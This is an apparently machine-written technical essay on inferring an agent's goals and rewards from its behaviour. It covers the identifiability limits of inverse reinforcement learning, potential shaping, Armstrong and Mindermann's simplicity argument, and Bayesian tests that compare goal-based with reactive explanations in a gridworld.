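The preferences an observer should infer from the driver's behaviour also depend on which theory of rational choice the driver follows. Suppose the observer sees an exit probability of 1/3 and knows that the two exits are worth 0 and 4 to the driver. If the driver is following the best advance plan, the motel must be worth 1. If the driver recalculates at each exit and the recalculation confirms the probability of 1/3, the motel must be worth 2.

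Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that choosing randomly at the moment of decision can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent can face the same decision more than once in a single run without being able to tell. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives a less artificial example. An agent with two memory states watches a coin and has to keep guessing whether it lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The best deterministic method is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. Even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, so this method is right only 57% of the time after 200 tosses and barely better than chance by 500. If the agent instead switches back to guessing 99% with a probability of about 3% whenever it sees heads, it is right at least 77% of the time after the first few dozen tosses. A random policy can therefore be the best one for a goal if the agent's memory is limited.

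### Whether memory limits could rank attributions

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge one permissible attribution more natural or useful than another. It therefore leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer might lie in bounded rationality. The bound they work out in most detail is limited memory, and there are at least two ways to apply it.

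Comparing a system only with policies that have limited memory can add permissible attributions but never remove any, because a policy that does at least as well as all others also does at least as well as any subset of them. For example, the testing environment still specifies the heater controller when we compare the controller only with policies that, like it, have at most two memory states.

The added attributions can be good ones. No environment specifies the coin-tossing driver unless we attribute a memory limit to him, in which case the motorway does. But his goal is still uncertain. A memoryless driver who wants only the *third* exit, and who turns off at each exit with probability q, succeeds with probability (1 − q)²q, which is highest at q = 1/3. That driver behaves exactly like Piccione and Rubinstein's, who wants the second exit and would settle for the motel.

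The memory limit is also partly a guess, because a system may have far more memory than its behaviour requires. A driver with an excellent memory who tosses coins for enjoyment has the same ε-transducer as the absent-minded driver.

Alternatively, one could limit the imagined environment's memory by preferring attributions with fewer states. The doom environment would then always rank first, since it has only one state. If the environment also has to specify the policy, the heater controller's testing environment is a strong candidate. It has three states, one for each of the controller's two states and one for doom. A realistic room, with walls that store heat and weather that changes, would need many more. This ranking would place an uninformative attribution above an informative one.

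Counting states also ignores the length of the rules that connect them. Suppose AlphaGo's policy network receives the whole board as input and always plays its top-rated move. Its testing environment needs only a few hundred states, one for each possible next move and one for doom, but the rules have to list the required move for every board. A preference for short descriptions would penalise that list, but that preference would be an assumption about simplicity and does not follow from any limit on memory.

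*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different distinction, which depends on the system's internal states. Virgo and colleagues consider a system that keeps itself and its surroundings within some set of acceptable conditions. For each internal state, an observer can list the states the surroundings could then be in and treat that list as the system's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as inputs arrive, so an observer can interpret any such system as having a model of its surroundings.

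Even a doorstop can be read as pursuing a goal. It has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial. The beliefs attributed to a detective who is eliminating suspects change with each clue. For cases between these extremes, they suggest that numerical scores might distinguish better interpretations from worse ones.

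This distinction, applied to teleo-environments, would count against the doom environment, where the attributed belief never changes. It would not count against the testing environment, where the attributed belief switches between "only heating will do now" and "only not heating will do now" each time the heater controller moves between its two states.

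## Which rewards a fully known policy leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning gives an observer less freedom than McGregor and colleagues do. In its basic form, the observer knows the real environment and the complete policy, and assumes that the system is an agent maximising a reward. The observer only has to work out which reward, but many rewards still fit the policy.

### Constant rewards

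Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

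Here R lists the reward for each state, and γ is the discount factor. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows π or takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows π. The condition is therefore that departing from π for one step never leads, on average, to more valuable states.

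A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition because it makes the left-hand side zero. Any other constant reward also meets it, since every action is optimal when none affects the reward. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule these rewards out. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one that cares about something, so a method that always recognised indifference would sometimes misjudge agents that do care.

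They also set aside differences of scale and zero point. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every environment they consider. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, cautions that adding a constant is harmless only if the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled. A robot that receives −1 per step until it leaves a maze will leave as quickly as it can. If an engineer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the robot will receive +1 per step and stay inside as long as it can.

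Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and chooses its next state at each step. Its discount factor is 0.9, and its policy is always to choose B. If rewards depend only on the state in which a step ends, Ng and Russell's condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Apart from scale and zero point, the only non-constant reward that fits is then 1 for each step ending in B and 0 for each step ending in A.

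This apparent success relies on there being only two states and on the reward depending only on where a step ends. With a third state, C, the policy of always choosing B would leave open whether the machine prefers A to C. If the reward may also depend on where a step begins, many more rewards fit the policy, even with two states.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a large family of rewards that share their optimal policies. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the new reward is

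R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is known as potential shaping. In the two-state machine, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The optimal policy is still to go to B and stay there, although staying in B now earns nothing. With the original reward, one would say the machine values being in B. With the new reward, one would say it values arriving in B, hates leaving, and doesn't care about being there.

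Shaping preserves the optimal policy because the added terms cancel. The first step of a path adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. In the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every path from a given starting state. From A, going to B and staying there is worth 10 under both rewards, and alternating between A and B forever is worth about 5.26 under both. From B, shaping lowers the value of every plan by 10. An observer who saw the machine's whole ranking of plans from each starting state, not just the best one, still couldn't tell the two rewards apart.

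Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the MDP. Engineers often add rewards to help a system learn faster, and some well-known failures came from added rewards that were not potential-based. Suppose an engineer adds a bonus of 10 for moving from A to B but no penalty for moving back. Starting from A, the machine can earn about 57.9 by moving back and forth, but only 20 by moving to B and staying there.

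For the heater controller's planner, whose discount factor is zero, shaping reduces to subtracting Φ(s). This raises or lowers both costs in one row of the planner's table by the same amount, so the same output still has the lower cost.

### What an agent's mistakes reveal

How much a policy leaves open also depends on how we assume the agent chooses. Suppose first that it always takes a best action and, when several tie, takes each of them some of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that its policy then rules out only rewards that make different actions best. This leaves open more rewards than potential shaping does. For example, the two-state machine's reward could still be 1 for moving from A to B, −5 for moving from B to A, and 0 for staying in either state.

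An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the discounted reward it would expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and β measures how strongly it favours better actions. Such an agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward, so the frequency of a mistake shows how much reward it loses. The table gives the behaviour of the two-state machine with β = 1.

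| Reward | Perfect agent | Boltzmann agent in A | Boltzmann agent in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for each step ending in B | always chooses B | chooses B 73% of the time | chooses B 73% of the time |
| 10 for A to B, −10 for B to A | always chooses B | 73% | 73% |
| 2 for each step ending in B | always chooses B | 88% | 88% |
| 1 for A to B, −5 for B to A | always chooses B | 52% | 98% |

The perfect agent behaves the same under all four rewards. The Boltzmann agent behaves the same under the first two, which differ by potential shaping, but differently under each of the others.

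Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the observer knows β, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose a lever takes the machine to A or B with equal probability. Pulling it could earn 0 in A and 4 in B, or 100 in A and −96 in B. Both average 2, so the machine would pull the lever equally often under either reward function.

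This extra information comes from strong assumptions about the mistakes. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know β can't determine the scale of the rewards. The apparent mistakes may also be optimal choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists derive the same choice probabilities by assuming that people always choose optimally but know things the observer doesn't. On that account, A is the best choice on the 27% of occasions when the two-state machine chooses it.

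Recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers very general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones, for agents whose reward includes a bonus for keeping their choices random. It finds that their behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to events of probability zero.

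*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions for picking out a single reward, one common in econometrics and one from machine learning. The econometric convention fixes the reward of one action in every state. If we apply it to the Boltzmann version of the two-state machine and set the reward for staying put to zero, the only reward left is 10 for moving from A to B and −10 for moving back. This would be wrong if an engineer had in fact given the machine 1 for each step ending in B.

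Often this doesn't matter, because someone who wants to copy the machine in the same environment can use any reward with the same optimal policy. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, this is why many researchers could ignore the problem, which appeared in practice when others tried to use a learned reward in a new environment. For example, if someone repairs the lever so that it always leads to B, pulling it is worth 4 under one of the two rewards and −96 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, one can give the actions any expected rewards by choosing a reward that fits the old behaviour.

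### Agents whose patience changes

The results so far assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. In studies of human behaviour, hyperbolic discounting often fits better, with a weight such as 1/(1 + t). This weight falls by a smaller fraction with each further step of delay, so a preference between two rewards can reverse as they get closer.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym. An agent can buy a membership, with a reward of −1, or go home. If it buys, it can then exercise, with a reward of −16 and another of 30 one step later, or go home. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After buying, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would rather go home.

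The agent's behaviour depends on how it handles this conflict. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys a membership and exercises. A naïve agent buys a membership, expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy a membership.

Suppose we know that an agent is naïve, discounts hyperbolically, and makes Boltzmann-style errors. Its behaviour still fits a very different reward, which gives 1 for buying a membership, −1 for exercising, and nothing for the benefit. As before, buying is worth 1 more than going home and exercising is worth 1 less, so every choice has the same probability. The first agent wants to be fit but keeps putting off exercise, while the second likes buying memberships and dislikes exercise. If both became consistently patient, with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, only the first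 would exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly all environments where every episode must end within a fixed number of steps, some reward other than the agent's own fits its behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds unless the agent's discounting over the first step matches the exponential rate. So an adviser who wanted to help people act on their considered preferences couldn't infer those preferences from behaviour alone, even with a correct model of how they procrastinate.

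### Inferring beliefs as well as rewards

Observers often don't know what an agent believes about its environment, so they can mistake a false belief for an unusual preference. Suppose the two-state machine gets a reward of 1 for each step ending in B and makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1, but believes that attempts to move from A to B work only half the time, when in fact they always work. Because it thinks returning to B is difficult, it stays there 86% of the time, instead of the 73% it would with a correct belief. It tries to move from A to B 71% of the time.

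An observer who assumes that the machine's beliefs are correct will find a reward that fits perfectly: 1 for each step spent staying in B, but only about 0.09 for the step from A to B. This inferred reward includes the effect of the machine's false belief. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns of this problem in studies of travellers, where a learned reward can also include the effects of constraints that the researcher left out. For example, someone who never takes the fast road may dislike it, may not know about it, or may be driving a lorry that is too tall for a bridge on that road.

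Counting the unknowns shows how much harder the joint problem is. With n states and m actions, a policy has n(m − 1) independent numbers, or 2 for the two-state machine. The machine's reward has nm = 4 numbers if it depends on the state and action, its beliefs about transitions have nm(n − 1) = 4, and its discount factor adds one more. Two observed numbers therefore have to determine nine. Even if the beliefs and the discount factor are known, the policy leaves two degrees of freedom in the reward, which are the values of the potential, Φ(A) and Φ(B).

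Outside knowledge can reduce the number of rewards that fit a known policy. An observer who knows that the two-state machine gets a reward of 1 for each step ending in B, and is unsure only of what it believes about the move from A to B, can work out from the 71% that it expects the move to work half the time. Economists also need outside assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market that inferred drivers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars and then predicted their behaviour under other taxes. Such predictions require the reward because a new tax would change the existing behaviour.

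*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's rewards and its picture of how the environment works as a single world model, which behaviour identifies only in part. The researchers then ask which actions the agent might take in a changed environment under any world model consistent with its behaviour. This set of possible actions may be enough if none of them is dangerous.

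In games, each player's behaviour also depends on the others'. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that a player's exact reward can be impossible to identify from a single fixed pair of policies. The researchers therefore look for a reward that would lead the player to respond to opponents in approximately the same way as the true one. They find that a fixed pair of policies can be insufficient for this too.

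### When the planner is unknown

In each case so far, the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, errors and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and the environment perfectly, and wants to recover p and R.

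Their Theorem 1 states that every reward is compatible with every policy π, given a suitable planner. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever the reward. Without some restriction on planners, a policy therefore rules out no reward. The theorem also states that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward, so the observer can rule out only planners that could never produce π.

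Armstrong and Mindermann then give three simple pairs, which they call "degenerate", that are compatible with any policy. The table applies them to the two-state machine that always chooses B.

| Pair | Reward | Planner | Description of the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (p_π, 0) | 0 for everything | Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | It wants nothing and chooses B anyway |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 for any action that π would take, otherwise 0 | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | It wants to make exactly the moves it makes |
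| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for any action that π would take, otherwise 0 | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | It hates the moves it makes and always makes them |

The second pair resembles the testing environment from the previous section, since one must know the policy before writing down the reward. The first pair, though it looks absurd, describes the table build of the heater controller quite accurately, because that build follows six rules and stores no costs. But Armstrong and Mindermann are interested in people, and the first pair would poorly describe someone who saves for a house or tries to give up smoking.

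Acting on the wrong pair could lead to poor results. Suppose a helper wants to serve a person's reward but can't tell what it is. The regret of the helper's policy π for a reward R is V*_R − V^π_R, the difference in expected discounted reward between the best possible policy and π. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have for any reward.

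One can prove this by adding the helper's regrets for a reward and its negative. Let D be the largest possible regret, and suppose that policy π′ has this regret for reward R. The helper's regret for R is V*_R − V^π_R. Its regret for −R is V*_{−R} + V^π_R, because negating the reward negates the value of every policy. Adding the two regrets cancels V^π_R and leaves V*_R + V*_{−R}. The best policy for −R does at least as well on −R as π′, so this sum is at least V*_R − V^{π′}_R = D. At least one of the two regrets is therefore D/2 or more.

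In the two-state example, suppose the person's reward is either 1 for each step ending in B and −1 for each step ending in A, or the reverse. A helper that always chooses B earns 10 under the first reward and −10 under the second, where its regret is 20. A helper that tosses a coin at every step earns 0 on average and has a regret of 10 under either reward.

### Whether simplicity can choose the pair

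When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, could exclude the degenerate pairs. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. A simplicity prior then gives less initial probability to longer programs, typically halving it for each additional bit.

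Two parts of the argument can be stated precisely. First, no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy, because a short program can apply p to R and obtain π. A short program can also turn π into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are never much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Second, if (p, R) is compatible with a policy, so is (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The two minus signs cancel, and adding them takes only a few symbols. So describing a person as competently pursuing R is almost as simple as describing them as wanting the opposite and being so consistently wrong that they achieve R.

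Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They conjecture that for a human policy, any reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far the person's choices fall short of rationality in every situation. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to account for why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify how strong it is for each individual. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for extracting preferences from behaviour.

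These claims all depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program. They exclude such languages by requiring that the operations that build the degenerate pairs, such as negation, add at most c bits for some small c, though how small c has to be is a matter of intuition.

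Even a small c can matter, though. If negating the planner and the reward takes 10 extra bits, a simplicity prior favours the original pair by about 1,000 to 1. The formal result is therefore weaker than the claim that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative. It shows that the preference depends on a few bits, and the heater controller's planner shows that those bits can easily favour the wrong pair. Because the planner minimises penalties, someone who reads its program literally, as a planner acting on a reward, would conclude that discomfort is the controller's reward and that it always gets as little of it as possible. The sensible reading requires negating both parts, which makes the program longer.

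The conjecture is easier to dispute. A critic can accept that a reasonable pair is very complex and reply that human behaviour is very complex too. The conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the shortest way to produce the policy, but the pair might be that shortest way. If so, the shortest programs for the degenerate pairs, which all contain π, would have to construct the reasonable pair first and then add something to it. A search that tried programs in order of length would then find the reasonable pair before the degenerate ones.

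Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a reasonable pair determines both the policy and a detailed list of the person's errors, whereas the errors implied by the degenerate pairs are trivial. If the list contains information that can't easily be worked out from the policy, a reasonable pair must be longer than a degenerate one. But if the reasonable pair is the shortest program for the policy, the list adds almost no length. The disagreement is about whether a short program could derive the biases from the policy. Nobody has found one, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has a complete human policy to start from.

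The critic's hypothesis is much more plausible for some systems than for others. For a chess program that searches many moves ahead for a win, the shortest description of its play probably consists of the rules of chess, a search procedure and the goal of winning. Simplicity would then favour the right planner and reward function, apart from the question of sign. The hypothesis is less plausible for people, because evolution didn't build them by choosing a reward function and attaching a planner to it. The shortest program for a human policy might simulate a brain and contain nothing that corresponds to a planner or a reward function.

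A critic can also object that the argument would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and these can be degenerate too, such as an empty starting state with a law that dictates everything that happens. Yet simplicity seems to serve physicists well. Armstrong replies in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that if two physical theories make identical predictions, no evidence will change their relative probability, but this is harmless because either theory can be used to make the predictions. Preferences are different because people want to act on them, and someone who tries to satisfy R will do the opposite of someone who tries to satisfy −R. This reply handles the problem of sign better than the rest of the objection. Physicists also ask what would have happened under other initial conditions, which they can't work out from a law that only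 dictates actual events, so they too need the right division between laws and initial conditions.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer an agent's rewards, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and that these can't be learned from observation. People agree to some extent about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong concludes that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that others adopt for some purpose, rather than a fact about the agent, and that people interpret each other this way so readily that it feels like a fact.

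Armstrong links this to Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett justifies the stance by its predictive success, but (p, R) and (−p, −R) both predict every action correctly, so predictive success gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The stance also requires the observer to treat the system as rational and to give it the desires it ought to have, which excludes an agent that always does what it most hates. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this requirement is a normative assumption, and an observer who adopts it has ruled out −R before looking at the behaviour.

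## Comparing goal-based and reactive explanations by Bayes' rule

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward for any system because it does not include the possibility that the system has no goal. Orseau and colleagues add that possibility. They compare how well goals and reaction rules predict a system's outputs, then use Bayes' rule to turn the comparison into a probability that the system is an agent.

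### Two mixtures and a posterior

Many rules or goals may fit the same record, so the method averages over them instead of choosing one. Each device d has a prior weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. The device mixture gives the outputs y, for the inputs x, the probability

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d d(y | x).

The mixture soon gives almost no weight to rules that predict badly, so it comes to predict about as well as its best rule. Its negative log likelihood never exceeds that of any rule d by more than −ln w_d, where w_d is the rule's prior weight.

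The agent mixture does the same for goals:

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x).

Each goal u is a utility function, and π_u is the behaviour it predicts. To find π_u, the observer takes a model of the environment and works out which actions are best for u at each step. The agent takes a best action except for errors at a rate ε, and chooses at random among equals. Since nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1. For T steps without an error or a tie, this gives

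∫₀¹ (1 − ε)ᵀ dε = 1/(T + 1).

The negative log probability of thirty flawless steps is therefore ln 31, or about 3.4, whereas it would be about 41.6 if each step were a random guess among four moves. Errors greatly reduce the probability, because the formula also divides by the number of ways they could have been spread over the record.

A constant reward fits any behaviour. But if the agent chooses at random among equally good actions, a constant reward predicts only that all outputs are equally likely, so it scores no better than guessing.

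The two mixtures each get a prior probability of ½, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

The odds in favour of an agent are M_g/M_d, which is e raised to the device's negative log likelihood minus the agent's.

Suppose an observer records 60 outputs of the heater controller, ten for each row of its table. The device mixture contains all 64 tables that assign "on" or "off" to the six rows. The agent mixture contains N goals, exactly one of which is best served by the controller's output in every row. If both mixtures allow for an unknown error rate, the right table and the right goal each give the record a probability of 1/61, and the other tables and goals add almost nothing. The odds in favour of an agent are then 64/N, and a thousand more readings would not change them. With four goals the odds are 16 to 1, with 64 they are even, and with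 640 they are 10 to 1 against.

### Six routes through a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a walled grid containing four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter chose the triangle's route. The agent mixture had four equally weighted goals, one for reaching each balloon. The devices received only the type of cell directly ahead (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and their own last move. The six cell types and four last moves give 24 contexts. A rule can assign any of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

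The device mixture also allows for errors, and it learns each context separately. If a context has come up n times and led to a particular move k times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. The log loss, which is the negative natural log of this probability, is therefore ln 4, or about 1.39, on the first visit to any context. If the system always makes the same move there, the loss falls to 0.92 on the second visit and 0.26 on the tenth.

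The table gives the negative log likelihood of each route under the two mixtures, and the odds that follow from them.

| Route | Device | Agent | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
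| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Switching goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

For the direct route, for example, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940.

A system that circles a block of four cells keeps returning to the same four contexts, and by the formula above the device mixture's loss over 25 such steps is about 18.1. Circling serves none of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues think the wall-follower stops looking like an agent once one knows the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn", although it could be described as wanting to avoid walls.

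The slow route took 66 steps when 36 were enough. The triangle must have made at least 15 wrong moves, which alone added more than 40 to the agent mixture's score. The agent mixture still scored better than the device mixture because the device mixture did so badly. Guessing every move at random would have scored 91.5, not much worse than the device mixture's 83.53.

For the random route, guessing would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture. The posterior probability of a device is still 0.92, because the method assumes that every record comes from one of the two mixtures. A high posterior may therefore simply mean that the other mixture fit the record slightly worse.

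On the switching route, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before getting there. People often change their minds like this, so Orseau and colleagues scored the route with an agent model that can change its goal, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. If the agent must keep one goal, its score worsens from 30.30 to 92.14, and the odds become about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. The verdict on this route therefore depends on whether the observer considers agents that can change goals.

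### What the agent model gets for free

The agent model starts with a map of the whole grid, whereas a device receives one cell at a time. The observer also solves the MDP for each balloon before scoring any route, and the comparison doesn't penalise the agent model for the map or the planning. The 940 to 1 ratio might therefore be due more to the agent model having a map than to it having a goal.

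As a check, suppose the device receives its position as input, so that each cell of the grid is a separate context. The shortest route to the blue balloon has 36 steps and never visits a cell twice. Because nothing the device learns in one cell applies to the next, its log loss on the first trip is ln 4 per step, or 49.9 in total, the same as for guessing. If nine of the steps could go either of two equally short ways, the agent model's log loss is about 11.2.

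But if the experimenter keeps returning the triangle to the start and it always takes the same route, the device has the better score from the 60th trip onwards. After n trips, the device's penalty is ln((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6) per cell, which grows more and more slowly. The agent model's penalty grows by ln 2 at each of the nine ties on every trip, because under that model the triangle chooses at random. Without ties, the agent model would keep the better score.

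A device could also match the agent from the first step, using the rule "move to a neighbouring cell from which the walk to the magenta balloon is shortest". This rule maps inputs to outputs without mentioning a goal, as long as the inputs include the position and the map. It isn't among the 280 trillion rules only because those rules receive too little input. The experiments therefore compare goals with *short-sighted* reactions, and they are a good test of that.

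The list of goals is just as selective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They argue that tests for goals assume the goals can be listed in advance at the right level of detail. A triangle that stops at the magenta balloon could equally have been heading for that corner of the grid.

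### Why evidence stops accumulating under a universal prior

An observer could try to avoid hand-picked lists of hypotheses by including every computable one. Solomonoff's simplicity prior covers all computable devices and gives a program of ℓ bits on some reference machine a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Orseau and colleagues suggest it as ideal if one ignores computing time, and mention that a similar prior could cover goals. But if a system's behaviour is computable and deterministic, goal-based and reactive descriptions can then each imitate the other with a fixed number of extra bits.

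To imitate agents, the device list needs one general program that reads a goal, does the planning and gives the predicted outputs. Suppose this interpreter takes a bits. For every goal of length ℓ(u) whose planning is computable, there is then a device of length ℓ(u) + a that makes exactly the same predictions. It follows that

M_d ≥ 2^(−a) M_g,

so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^a, however long the record.

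To imitate a deterministic device d, the agent list needs only the reward from Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which is 1 for doing what d would do and 0 otherwise. Suppose it adds b bits to the program for d. The best action is always what d would do, so the agent makes no errors, and

M_g ≥ 2^(−ℓ(d) − b) / (T + 1).

M_d is at most 1, so the odds in favour of a device never exceed 2^(ℓ(d) + b) × (T + 1).

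Evidence normally accumulates much faster than this. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, each toss adds an average of about half a bit of evidence that the coin is biased this way rather than fair, and the odds pass any limit within a reasonable number of tosses. Here, the evidence for an agent cannot exceed *a* bits. The evidence for a device can keep growing, but after T steps it is at most log₂(T + 1) bits above a constant, which is about 10 bits after a thousand steps and 20 after a million.

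Even that slow growth comes from averaging over error rates and has nothing to do with goals. Under this averaging, no goal can give the observed behaviour a probability above 1/(T + 1), while a correct device can predict it with certainty. The observer therefore eventually classifies even a flawless planner as a device, after about a million steps at the latest if the interpreter takes 20 bits. Giving some prior weight to an error rate of exactly zero prevents this and leaves only the constants in the comparison.

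The constants may be large. An interpreter of 200 bits would allow odds of up to 10⁶⁰ to 1 in favour of an agent, while the direct route's odds of 940 to 1 correspond to only about 10 bits. So a record can provide strong evidence that the shortest description of a system includes planning. But it can't show whether a program made up of a planner and a goal belongs on the list of agents or the list of devices, because the program is on both. The length of the interpreter also depends on the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in planning instruction, a might be 5 bits, and the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed 32 to 1.

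Random behaviour is an exception. Suppose a heater controller's relay fails 10% of the time after cold readings and 30% of the time after hot ones, and that the two kinds of reading are equally common. A model of an agent with a single error rate fits best when that rate is 20%, but it still fits worse than the correct device model by about 0.05 bits per reading. After ten thousand readings, the odds overwhelmingly favour a device. But this depends on the model of error, because a Boltzmann-rational agent that cared less about hot rooms could produce the same two failure rates.

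The imitation gets even easier if the observer can also choose the agent's beliefs. Orseau and colleagues observe that a universal prior over rewards would amount to inverting AIXI, an ideal agent that plans with a universal prior over all computable environments. But universal priors differ, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, for any computable policy, there is one under which AIXI gets almost exactly the reward that policy would get in every environment. This prior makes it very probable that AIXI will never receive reward again if it deviates from the policy, much like the testing environment for the heater controller. The observer can therefore explain the behaviour by strange beliefs instead of a strange reward.

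### Charging programs for running time

The interpreter looks cheap because Solomonoff's prior counts the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. Orseau and colleagues propose using a speed prior for the devices, which gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one in which a program p that takes t steps to produce the record has a weight of

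2^(−ℓ(p)) / t.

Doubling a program's running time then reduces its prior probability by the same factor as adding one bit to its length. They prove that a predictor based on this prior makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time. The predictor is impractical, though, because computing the prior takes doubly exponential time.

A speed prior penalizes a device that imitates an agent for the computation its planning takes. The size of the penalty depends on the task. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and that games last about 150 moves. Searching all 250¹⁵⁰ sequences would incur a penalty of about 1,200 bits. But if a program could find the shortest routes through the gridworld in a hundred thousand steps, the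 penalty would be only about 17 bits, so imitation would still be easy there.

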